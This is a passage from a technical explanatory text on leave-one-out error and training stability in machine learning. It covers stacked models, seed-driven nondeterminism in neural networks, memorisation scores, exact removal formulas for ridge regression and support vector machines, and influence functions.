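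A stack fits this scheme if the combiner's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose replacing a point moves each base model's output by at most β. Then any weighted average of the old base models is within β of the average of the new ones with the same weights. The gap between test and training error is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

a measure of how varied the sets are + (1 + 2βm)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

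For β = 0.001, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.12. The other term comes from allowing any combiner, and it grows with the number of different predictors the combiner could reach. Foster and colleagues apply the theory to bagging with weights learned from the data, which the fixed-weight bound did not cover, and to learners that build a representation of the data before fitting a predictor to it.

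Stacking also commonly uses non-negative weights that add up to 1, as the software described in *pystacked* (2022) typically does. With these weights, the combiner averages the changes in the base models instead of amplifying them. The FGA's nodes don't limit their weights in this way.

Unlike the FGA, the same software trains its combiner only on held-out predictions. It trains each base model on all but one part of the data, records the model's predictions on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. A combiner trained on predictions for the base models' own training points would give too much weight to models that overfit. For example, it would rely completely on the single-nearest-neighbour rule, even if the labels were coin flips. An FGA node learns from the outputs that earlier nodes give on their own training points, and the test of whether to keep the node uses those points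 again.

At each node, the FGA keeps either the old SVM or the new one, but combining models with weights has an advantage over choosing one. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (2023) proves that, for nested regression models that differ in size by at least three dimensions, a stack with suitable non-negative weights has a lower average error than the single model that the data select as best. The gain is larger when the signal is weak and the sample small, which describes Pyrim, with its 40 training points, better than Space GA.

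### Replacing every point at once

A different guarantee for stacks concerns two people who build the same kind of stack from entirely separate data. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, measure their disagreement by D, the average squared difference between the two stacks' predictions on a fresh input. Let R_k be the average test error, under squared loss, of the best linear combination of k independently trained base models. Then the average of D is at most

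4(R_k − R_2k)

The proof imagines a third predictor, the average of the two stacks:

1. For squared loss, D equals twice the sum of the two stacks' test errors, minus four times the test error of their average. The more the stacks disagree, the more averaging them would help.
2. The average is a linear combination of all 2k base models, so its error is no lower than that of the best such combination.
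3. The best combination of 2k models has an average error of R_2k, and each stack has an average error of R_k. Substituting these gives the bound.

If ten base models give an error of 0.105 and twenty give 0.100, D is at most 4 × (0.105 − 0.100) = 0.02, and the two stacks typically differ by no more than about 0.14. The disagreement can come arbitrarily close to the bound, so the factor of 4 cannot be lowered.

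Eaton and colleagues distinguish their measure from Bousquet and Elisseeff's because it concerns predictions instead of losses and replaces the whole training set instead of one point. It still limits the average effect of one point. Two predictors that share all but one of their training points are, on average, at least as close as two that share none, so replacing a single point changes the predictions by at most D in mean square. This bound is an average over training sets, so it does not determine how far the most influential point could move the stack.

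The theorem also assumes that the combiner finds the best weights for the whole population, so removing a point can change the stack only through the base models, not through the combining weights. In practice, those weights also come from a finite sample.

Two stacks can agree closely and both be inaccurate. Eaton and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all base models are useless and a very rare one is perfect. Doubling a stack's size hardly lowers its error until the stack is large enough to be likely to contain the perfect model, so small stacks agree closely even though their error is high.

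## Retraining deep networks with one example changed

An SVM trained twice on the same data returns the same weights, so if they change after a point is removed, the removal is the cause. Deep networks can vary between training runs even when the data stays the same. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, with a different random seed each time. Any two of the networks disagreed on about 10.7 per cent of the test images. Someone who removes one training image and retrains with a new seed will therefore see about a tenth of the predictions change, even if that image had no influence.

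### Two ways to isolate one example

In a fixed-seed design, both runs start from the same weights and use the same data order and the same augmentations (random crops and flips of the images), so that only the training set differs. Graphics processors still round slightly differently from run to run, whatever the seed. A deterministic mode prevents this, but Summers and Dinneen report that it reduces training speed by about 15 per cent. Deleting an example also usually changes the data order, because the same seed shuffles a shorter list differently. Replacing the example with another avoids this.

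In an averaged design, researchers train many networks with the example and many without it, each with its own seed, and compare the averages. Averaging reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose networks label some test image correctly in half of all runs. With 100 runs on each side, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 0.07, which is too large to detect a true effect of 0.01. Detecting that effect would take about 20,000 runs on each side.

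Averaging over seeds and fixing the seed measure different effects of removing an example. Suppose a model is equally likely to predict either of two classes across seeds, with or without the example. The averaged effect of removing it is then zero, but in a fixed-seed experiment the prediction may flip half the time, because the removal changes the course of training. Over many seeds, the average size of the fixed-seed change is never smaller than the size of the change in the average. The stability s that Hardt and colleagues bound for SGD is defined by averaging over the random choices before comparing, so a fixed-seed experiment can overstate it. However, their proof follows two runs that share the same random choices, and a fixed-seed experiment tests that argument directly.

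Research on machine unlearning, which tries to erase an example's effect from a trained network, faces the same problem. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) used 75 training seeds for its image classifiers and found that the results depend on which trained network the unlearning starts from. Repeating the unlearning with new random choices does not show this variation, because every repeat starts from the same network.

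### Weight distance under a fixed seed

Hardt and colleagues tested their theory experimentally in 2016. They set aside a random training example and made a second copy of the remaining data in which that example replaced another one. They trained the same network on both versions with the same random seed, and every 100 steps they measured the distance between the two sets of weights in each layer.

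They used four data sets:

- MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network.
- CIFAR-10, with three convolutional layers, a constant step size, and no weight decay, dropout or augmentation.
- ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with AlexNet and its usual regularisation.
- Penn Treebank, 929,000 words of training text, with a two-layer recurrent network that predicts the next word.

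The two networks' weights moved apart, but the distance between them grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth. Hardt and colleagues concluded that their bounds are pessimistic.

The weight distance and the generalisation gap often rose together, although a network can have a small gap even if its weights move a long way. Because both quantities grow during training anyway, comparisons between settings are better evidence of a link. When Hardt and colleagues replaced the usual loss on MNIST with squared error, both the gap and the distance became somewhat smaller. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10, as the convex bound would suggest. On ImageNet, the size of the network affected the gap much less than the step size did.

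They also varied where in each epoch (a full pass over the data) the swapped example appeared. With AlexNet, the distance was considerably larger when the example appeared at the start than at the end. This fits the burn-in argument in their proof.

The paper describes no control pair trained on identical data. Without one, it is unclear how much of the distance came from the swapped example and how much from rounding differences that training amplified.

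### One bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen measured how much variation each source of noise causes by varying one source at a time over 100 runs and holding the others fixed. In a final experiment, they fixed every source and changed one randomly chosen initial weight by a single bit, the smallest change the number format allows.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Test images on which two networks disagree |
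|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Processor rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Changing one bit caused almost as much variation as choosing new random values for all the weights. In one pair of runs, the accuracies differed by 0.18 points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. After 500 epochs they were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. The table's last row shows that networks with such similar accuracy still label many images differently.

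The same thing happened with other image networks and with a recurrent language model. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where accuracy is about 99 per cent. There, the one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30 per cent of images, compared with 0.56 per cent for all noise sources together.

The effect requires more than one layer. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, no test predictions changed. The standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.28 points with one fully connected hidden layer and to 0.14 with one convolutional hidden layer. This is consistent with the SGD bounds, which are much tighter for convex losses such as the linear classifier's.

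Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, studied when during training networks are this sensitive. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and continued training both with the same noise. At the end they measured the loss barrier between the two networks, which is how far the training loss rises above its values at the endpoints along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. If there is no barrier, the two networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss.

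At the start of training, changing a single weight produced a high barrier. After 0.5 per cent of training, the same changes produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, only a change a tenth of the size of the initial weights produced any barrier. A wider and shallower network was less sensitive, as was one with a longer warm-up (the early period of small steps), but both were still sensitive early in training. Reordering the units of one network to match the other did not lower the barriers, so the two networks had probably learned different functions.

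*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar early phase on CIFAR-10. Changes of size 10⁻⁷ had large effects only before about step 2,500 for one network and step 100 to 500 for another.

Summers and Dinneen found no such phase. When they trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the noise vary, final accuracy varied nearly as much as with noise from the start. Unlike Kwok and colleagues, who made a single change, Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training. They also measured accuracy instead of barriers, and networks in the same valley can still disagree on individual images. The continuing noise is probably the more important difference, because Zhou and colleagues found that a single late change left both the barrier and the disagreement on test images low.

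Fixing the seed does not remove the noise, because swapping an example is itself a disturbance, and a much larger one than changing a single bit. Suppose the batch size is 128, the step size is 0.1 and the two examples' gradients differ by a vector of length 1. The swap then moves the weights by about 0.0008 the first time training reaches the swapped example, more than a million times as far as a one-bit change. In a run of 200 epochs, the first 0.5 per cent of training is one pass over the data, so the disturbance always begins within the sensitive phase. Much of the final difference between the networks may therefore be amplified noise that almost any other change would also have caused.

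A fixed-seed experiment therefore needs a control, such as two runs that use identical data but differ in one bit. Only a difference larger than the control's is evidence about the example, and only the amount by which it is larger counts.

### People whose predictions change

An unstable prediction matters to the person it concerns, whatever the cause. Black and Fredrikson (2021), in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, give the example of a loan applicant whose approval depends on whether an unrelated person's record was in the training data. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of a prediction for person x as

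max over i and k of |Pr[f(x) = k] − Pr[f₋ᵢ(x) = k]|

where i runs over the training records, k over the possible labels, and the probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices. Unlike uniform stability, this score keeps the training set fixed. It also ignores whether a prediction is right, since a consistent mistake is not arbitrary. With a fixed seed every probability is 0 or 1, so the score is 1 if removing some record changes the label and 0 otherwise.

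Black and Fredrikson fixed the random seed, turned off the processor's random rounding, and trained one network on each of five data sets. They then trained 100 more networks per data set (50 for Labeled Faces in the Wild), each without one randomly chosen record, and counted the predictions that changed in at least one of them. German Credit records whether 1,000 people are good credit risks, and Adult contains US census data for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. Seizure contains brain recordings, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothes. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains photographs for predicting whether two of them show the same person.

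| Data set | Network accuracy | Generalisation gap (points) | Predictions changed by at least one removal | Accuracy of a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 75.0% | 25.0 | about 7% | 74.5% |
| Adult | 84.2% | 3.4 | about 10% | 84.0% |
| Seizure | 97.4% | 2.6 | about 4% | 81.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.1% | 2.1 | 6–8% | 83.7% |
| Labeled Faces | 87.0% | 6.0 | about 77% | 57.9% |

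In the Adult data, a network predicted with 0.87 confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a bachelor's degree earned more than $50,000. When one 39-year-old man with an eleventh-grade education who worked in the service industry was removed, the retrained network predicted the opposite. The same removal changed 603 predictions, about 2 per cent of the data set. On the face data, removing one image changed about 12 per cent of predictions, while accuracy changed by less than 2 percentage points.

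Each percentage in the table counts the predictions that changed in at least one of many removals, so it is much higher than the percentage that a typical removal changes. The percentages would probably rise further with more removals, because the definition takes the worst case over the whole training set. If each removal on Adult changed an independent random 2 per cent of predictions, 100 removals would change 87 per cent of them at least once. The actual figure is about 10 per cent, so the same people's predictions must change repeatedly.

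On Adult, the unstable predictions were mostly for people close to the decision boundary, but on most of the other data sets many had a confidence above 0.9. The face data had an extra source of noise because the program drew its training pairs at random during each run. With a fixed set of pairs and 25 removals, the share of unstable predictions was still about 69 per cent, although accuracy fell to 76 per cent.

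The generalisation gap does not predict these rates. German Credit has by far the largest gap but a lower rate than Adult. An Adult network trained on inputs altered to cause mistakes (adversarial training) had a gap of about zero, yet removals changed about 25 per cent of its predictions. Changes in individual predictions can cancel out in the gap, as they can in the test error. Adversarial training roughly doubled the rate on most data sets. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, had little effect on it.

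Linear models were much more stable on every data set except the faces, where they did little better than guessing. Outside Fashion-MNIST, their predictions changed only for people whose predicted probability was within 10 points of 50 per cent. The linear model was about as accurate as the network on Adult but 16 points less accurate on Seizure.

Changing the random seed had a similar effect to removing a record. In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, 100 new seeds changed more predictions than the removals did on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, but fewer on Adult and Seizure. This fits the one-bit experiments. The rates mostly measure how easily any disturbance changes a person's label, so they give little information about the influence of the particular person removed.

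Black and Fredrikson prove that differential privacy with parameter ε keeps the averaged version of the score below e^ε − 1 (about 0.11 for ε = 0.1) plus a small allowance. But differentially private algorithms work by adding randomness, so a person's label can still vary from run to run even when no one's record changes.

### Measuring memorisation for every example at once

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) made the averaged design computationally feasible. They measure how strongly an algorithm memorises example i as the probability that a network trained on all the data labels xᵢ correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without example i. A score of 1 means the network gets the label right only if the example is in its training set. Feldman's long-tail argument implies that accurate networks should have many such examples.

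Estimating one score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs, so scoring 50,000 examples separately would take about 5 million. Feldman and Zhang instead reuse every network for every example:

1. Draw many random subsets, each containing 70 per cent of the training data, and train one network on each.
2. For example i, separate the networks whose subset contained it from those whose subset did not.
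3. Subtract the share of correct answers on xᵢ in the group without the example from the share in the group with it.

They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet. About 1,400 of these were trained with any given example and 600 without it, so the standard error of each score is at most about 0.024. They trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and another 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

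The drawback is that the scores describe training on 70 per cent of the data. Suppose a network labels two nearly identical photographs correctly if and only if it has trained on at least one of them. On the full data, removing one leaves the other, so both scores are 0. In the subsets, the other photograph is missing 30 per cent of the time, so both scores are 0.3. Larger subsets would reduce this effect, but fewer networks would be trained without each example.

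On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 examples scored above 0.25. High scores were expected because, by the leave-one-out identity, the average score should be close to the generalisation gap at the same training size. CIFAR-100 networks trained on 70 per cent of the data had a test error of 27.7 per cent, so if they fitted their training data almost perfectly, the average score was about 0.28. The experiment also showed which examples account for this average. Typical images scored near 0, and atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled ones scored near 1.

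Removing the 32 per cent of ImageNet examples with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised examples therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than random ones, even though they included mislabelled images. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen examples are easy and add little.

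Feldman and Zhang also used these networks to measure how much each training example helps with each test image. They looked for pairs of a training example and a test image from the same class in which including the training example raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of those images, only one training example had an effect this large. Feldman's theory predicts this pattern for rare subgroups with a single representative in the training data.

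To check that these effects were real, they retrained CIFAR-100 networks 100 times with all the data and 100 times without the training examples in the 1,015 pairs they had found there. These examples make up at most 2 per cent of the training set. Removing them lowered accuracy by 2.54 points, from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72 to 45 per cent, and this drop accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points.

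Part of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together, which are common in CIFAR-100. Memorisation would help less on a test set without near-copies of training images. However, more than 80 per cent of the pairs had influences below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

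Feldman and Zhang also tried a method 720 times faster than full retraining. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal features fixed, and retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier, on each subset. Only 38 examples then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The last layer was very stable, but the fixed features came from a network trained on every example, so leaving an example out when retraining the last layer did not remove its influence on the features. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers.

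### Single examples in language models

Researchers also apply this subsampling idea to language models, where they usually call the score counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the same difference, but with accuracy on a passage in place of a correct label. The comparison matters because a model may predict a common phrase well without having seen that passage. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) uses a version based on loss to compare languages. Training and test texts were most clearly separated in English and overlapped most in French.

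Training many language models is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper methods. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models trained the same way on a random split of the corpus gives an estimate that is correct on average. However, an estimate from one pair is noisy because it depends on the particular split and on the randomness in both training runs.

The result can also depend on when in training the models are compared. A model trained without a passage may predict it best midway through training and worse later, as it starts to overfit. Suppose its loss on the passage falls to 2.0 and then rises to 2.5 by the end, while a model trained with the passage finishes at 2.2. If we compare final losses, the second model has memorised the passage. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter test, called contextual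 memorisation, in which the loss must fall below the lowest value reached without the passage. That value is 2.0 here, so the second model has not memorised the passage by this test.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single exposure to a passage. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a 124-million-weight language model, from scratch, using eight seeds and four conditions. Each run had 9,536 steps of 256 text rows. At step 200, they replaced one row with text containing a 194-token passage. They compared runs that shared a seed, as in the fixed-seed approach, and repeated the comparison over eight seeds, as in the averaged approach.

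The models learned the passage from one exposure and then lost it. At the final step, Speck and Shepard could not detect an effect for either passage, one real and one invented. The experiment could have detected differences of 0.025 and 0.079 nats, the unit of the model's log loss. Smaller effects may have remained, and the effect of a passage that appears near the end of training would have less time to fade.

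The change showed much more clearly in the weights than in the predictions. The distance between the weights of an altered model and its unaltered counterpart was 44.1 per cent of the distance between models with different seeds. But the loss barrier between them was only 3.0 per cent of the barrier between seeds. The results of Kwok and colleagues would suggest a low barrier, because the replacement came about 2 per cent of the way through training, after the period in which they found image networks most sensitive. A fixed-seed experiment that measured only weight distance would have made the effect of this one row look far larger than its effect on the model's predictions.

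Facts usually appear in many documents, so removing one passage may not stop a model from learning a fact. *Rewriting History* (2025) retrained language models after adding or removing documents relevant to particular facts. Adding the documents consistently helped models learn the fact and removing them suppressed learning, but some models learned a fact even without the documents identified as relevant to it.

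Even with a small model, Speck and Shepard needed 32 full training runs to study a few versions of one changed row. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) avoids retraining by using checkpoints from a single run to estimate how far each example moves the model towards its final weights.

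## Computing the effect of removal without retraining

The effect of removing a training point can sometimes be computed without retraining. For a model fitted by least squares, the fit to all m points determines the fit with any one of them removed. Support vector machines also allow exact removal. For neural networks, the effect can only be estimated, and the estimates often disagree with the results of retraining.

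### An exact formula for ridge regression

Ridge regression fits a weighted sum w·x by minimising

(1/m) Σ (y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

Let e be the residual at point i, yᵢ − w·xᵢ, after training on all m points. Let r be the residual at the same point after training without it, keeping the factor 1/m. Three steps lead from e to r:

1. Take the weights w₋ᵢ trained without point i and put the point back, but with its label changed to w₋ᵢ·xᵢ. The weights w₋ᵢ fit this label exactly, so they still minimise the objective. Changing one label therefore has the same effect as removing the point.
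2. The best weights are w = A⁻¹ Σ y x, where A is the matrix Σ xxᵀ with mλ added to each diagonal entry. Changing label yᵢ by an amount c moves the weights by c A⁻¹xᵢ, and moves the prediction at xᵢ by ch, where h = xᵢ·A⁻¹xᵢ. Statisticians call h the leverage of the point.
3. The label changes by w₋ᵢ·xᵢ − yᵢ, which is −r. The prediction at xᵢ therefore changes by −hr, so r = e + hr.

Solving for r gives

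r = e / (1 − h)

and the new weights are w₋ᵢ = w − r A⁻¹xᵢ.

In the three-point example from the first section there is no penalty, and A is the sum of the squares x², which is 14. The point (3, 4) has h = 9/14 and e = 5/14, so r is 1. Removing the point lowers the slope by 3 × 1/14, from 17/14 to 1, which matches the result of refitting the line. The other two points have residuals r of −3/13 and −0.6, and squaring all three gives the leave-one-out losses in the original table. On these data, adding a penalty of mλ = 1 raises A to 15 and the leave-one-out error from 0.47 to 0.80.

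Monari and Dreyfus, in *Withdrawing an example from the training set*, interpret a point's leverage as the number of parameters, counted fractionally, that the model uses to fit that point. Without a penalty, the leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters. In the example, the only parameter is the slope, so they add up to 1, and the point (3, 4) has leverage 9/14. When a point's leverage is near 1, the model uses nearly a whole parameter to fit it. Its training residual is then tiny and is a poor guide to how well the model would predict the point if trained without it.

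The formula is exact only for squared loss. Cawley (2007), in *Model Selection for Kernel Probit Regression*, adapted it to a classifier that outputs probabilities. Training this classifier involves solving a series of weighted least-squares problems, and Cawley applied the formula to the last one. On 13 benchmark data sets, choosing settings by this approximate leave-one-out error gave test errors that did not differ significantly from those obtained with five-fold cross-validation. The approximation adds almost no computation because training already produces the matrix it needs.

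### Kernels and very wide networks

The same formula holds with a kernel, where h is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + mλI)⁻¹. K is the m × m table of similarities between training points, and I is the identity matrix. A single matrix inversion gives all m leave-one-out residuals.

If λ is zero and K is invertible, the model fits every training point perfectly. Then e = 0 and h = 1, and the formula reads 0/0. But for any positive λ, both e and 1 − h contain a factor of mλ, which cancels. Letting λ shrink to zero leaves

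r = (K⁻¹y)ᵢ / (K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Suppose two training points with labels +1 and −1 have similarity 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves. The model trained on both points has zero training error, but the formula gives a leave-one-out residual of 2/1.33 = 1.5 at the first point. A model trained on the second point alone predicts −0.5 at the first, which confirms the residual, since 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5.

*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) uses this limit to compute the leave-one-out error of infinitely wide neural networks. The neural tangent kernel links networks to kernel methods. It measures the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs. For the two-layer model f(x) = v·u·x, the gradient is (vx, ux), so the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′, or 13xx′ when u = 2 and v = 3. Training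 changes u and v, and therefore the kernel. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights and small steps, however, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays almost constant, and gradient descent then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel.

Bachmann and colleagues computed the kernel for a five-layer fully connected network and applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10. The leave-one-out loss and accuracy closely followed the test loss and accuracy, even with about 500 training points. With 20,000 points the estimates were very precise.

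Bachmann and colleagues then replaced a growing share of the 20,000 labels with random ones, and the leave-one-out and test curves matched almost perfectly at every noise level. Unlike uniform stability, the leave-one-out error depends on the actual data, so it rises as the labels get worse. They trained on the noisy labels but scored each left-out prediction against the original label, to match their clean test set. Someone who has only the noisy labels would have to score against those, and would get an estimate of the error on equally noisy new data.

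The match also held under double descent, a pattern in many models where test error rises to a sharp peak when the number of features is about equal to the number of training points, then falls as features are added. When Bachmann and colleagues trained the output layer of a network with a random, frozen first layer on 5,000 digits, the test error and the leave-one-out error peaked at the same width.

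The formula explains the peak. If the features can fit any labels except along one direction, given by a unit vector v with m entries, then the leave-one-out residual at point i is (v·y)/vᵢ. For 5,000 points, a typical entry of v is about 0.014 and some are far smaller, so the residuals can be very large. Bachmann and colleagues proved that if the eigenvectors of K point in uniformly random directions, the leave-one-out loss at the peak grows at least in proportion to m.

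Ordinary networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they learn features. The formula still applies to the last layer if the other layers stay frozen. Bachmann and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet, retrained only the last layer on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and compared the two accuracies. They repeated this with random weights in the frozen layers.

| Network | Test accuracy, pre-trained | Leave-one-out accuracy, pre-trained | Test accuracy, random | Leave-one-out accuracy, random |
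|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 67.2% | 67.5% | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | 57.6% | 58.2% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| VGG16 | 56.6% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet161 | 72.5% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 49.9% |

This works because the frozen layers were not trained on the CIFAR-10 images, whereas those in Feldman and Zhang's faster method were trained on the images being left out.

### Choosing among perfect fits

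When a model has more features than training points, infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero on a linear least-squares problem converges to the shortest of them, the minimum-norm solution. Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem gives no guarantee for this solution, because their bound is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty, and this problem has no penalty.

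Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, bounded the expected rise in loss at a training point when that point is removed, which is an average rather than a worst case. Their upper bound applies to any solution that fits the data exactly and is smallest for the minimum-norm solution. It grows with the condition number of the kernel matrix K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. For random data, this ratio is largest when there are as many features as training points, which is where the double-descent peak occurs.

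Rangamani and colleagues conclude that the minimum-norm solution has the lowest test error of all the perfect fits. That doesn't follow, because the solution with the smallest upper bound on its error need not have the smallest error. Suppose the only training point is x = (1, 1) with answer 1, and the true weights are (1, 0). The minimum-norm solution is (0.5, 0.5), which makes errors on new inputs, while (1, 0) also fits the training point and makes none, despite its larger norm.

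The simulation had 200 training points, 1,000 random features and target values that were an exact linear function of the features. Adding longer and longer vectors to the minimum-norm solution, chosen to leave the training predictions unchanged, steadily raised the test error. If the added vector is unrelated to the true weights, it only adds noise to predictions on new inputs, so the test error must rise on average. The minimum-norm solution was the best in this experiment but still predicts poorly. Its expected test error is about 80 per cent of the error from always predicting zero, because the 200 points determine the weights along only a fifth of the 1,000 directions.

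### Taking a point out of a support vector machine

An SVM has no formula as simple as e/(1 − h), because removing a point can change which other points are support vectors. *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) shows how to track these changes exactly.

The algorithm tracks each point's influence α and three groups of points: those on the margin, those inside it or on the wrong side (α = C), and those beyond it (α = 0). To remove a point, it gradually lowers that point's α to zero while adjusting the bias and the α of the points on the margin so that these points stay on it. As long as no point changes group, these adjustments are proportional to the drop in α, and solving one set of linear equations gives them. The algorithm can therefore go directly to the next change of group, update the equations, and repeat. After a finite number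 of these steps, it reaches the same support vector machine that retraining would give.

To find the leave-one-out error, much of this work is unnecessary:

- A point with α = 0 needs no calculation, because it is not a support vector.
- A point that the full machine already misclassifies counts as an error straight away, because removing it can only make its own output worse.
- For any other point, the algorithm can stop as soon as the output at that point changes sign.

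In the earlier example of 1,000 identical inputs with 900 positive labels, the algorithm immediately counts the 100 negative points as errors. If a positive point loses its influence, its copies compensate and the output there stays at 1. The algorithm therefore finds the exact leave-one-out error of 10 per cent.

A full leave-one-out pass takes about as much time and memory as training the machine once by the same method, whereas retraining for each removed point would take m runs. Cauwenberghs and Poggio also tried stopping after the first jump and extending the straight line, which gave satisfactory results in most but not all cases. The slope of that line is the squared distance from the removed point to a weighted combination of the points on the margin, much like the span of Chapelle and Vapnik. *Multiple Incremental Decremental Learning of Support Vector Machines* describes a later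 algorithm that removes several points at once, which is faster than removing them one by one.

### Influence functions

Influence functions extend the idea to any model with a smooth loss, but they only approximate the effect of removal. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them from robust statistics into machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Suppose the weights w minimise the average loss over the m training points, with any penalty included in the loss. Give point i a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises the average loss plus ε times the loss at point i. The minimum moves by some Δ. At the new minimum the gradient must be zero again, and to first order this means

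HΔ + ε gᵢ = 0

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at point i and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore Δ = −ε H⁻¹gᵢ. Removing the point corresponds to ε = −1/m, so

w₋ᵢ − w ≈ (1/m) H⁻¹gᵢ

Multiplying the estimated change in w by the gradient of the loss at a test point estimates the change in loss at that point. The derivation assumes that w is exactly at a minimum and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction, so that the Hessian H has an inverse. It also assumes that removing the training point leaves the curvature nearly unchanged.

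For the three-point line, H is 28/3 and the gradient at (3, 4) is −15/7, so the influence-function formula gives a change in slope of −0.077. The true change is −0.214. For least squares, the estimate is always 1 − h times the true change, here 5/14, because the formula uses the curvature of all the points, including the removed one. Its relative error is therefore largest for the points with the highest leverage. With a hundred copies of each point, h is 0.006 and the estimate is within 1 per cent of the true change.

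Computing H⁻¹ directly is impractical for a large network, since a million weights make a matrix with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang instead used products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. For each test point, they solved once for H⁻¹ times the test gradient, then multiplied the result by the gradient of every training point. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, replaced H with a matrix built only from first derivatives. This reduces the compute for each product from about four evaluations of the model to three. They also proved that the estimates remain accurate for convex problems, even when the penalty has kinks.

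### How the estimates compare with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the formula on logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth convex loss, using all 55,000 MNIST training digits. They chose a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes.

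For a linear SVM, the formula failed at first. The hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so its second derivative is zero, and H contains only the curvature of the penalty, 2λ. For any point inside the margin, the formula then predicts a movement of ‖xᵢ‖/(2λm), the worst case in Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem. In the example with 900 positive labels, it predicts that removing a negative point moves the weight by 0.05, but the weight doesn't move. Koh and Liang trained the SVM with the ordinary hinge but rounded off its corner when calculating influence. The predicted changes then had a correlation of 0.95 with those from retraining.

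They also tried a small convolutional network with about 2,600 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Its training had not converged and H had negative eigenvalues, so they added a constant to the diagonal of H, which is called damping. The correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential points. But they started each run without a point from the weights of the fully trained network instead of from scratch, which keeps the run near the same minimum.

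Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that it is unusual for influence estimates to agree this well with retraining when the model is a neural network. They first used networks small enough that H could be calculated exactly, trained on the Iris data, and compared how influence functions and retraining from the trained weights ranked the most influential training points. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks eight layers deep did considerably worse than shallow ones. Approximating the product with H⁻¹ made little difference on these networks, so most of the error came from the first-order formula itself. The sharpest curvature of the loss rose with depth, which makes a first-order estimate less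 accurate. On ImageNet, even retraining gave noisy results, so it was not a reliable standard for judging the estimates.

### What the formula estimates in a network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured where the disagreement comes from. They divided it into five parts:

- *Warm-start gap*: retraining from scratch can end in a different minimum from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
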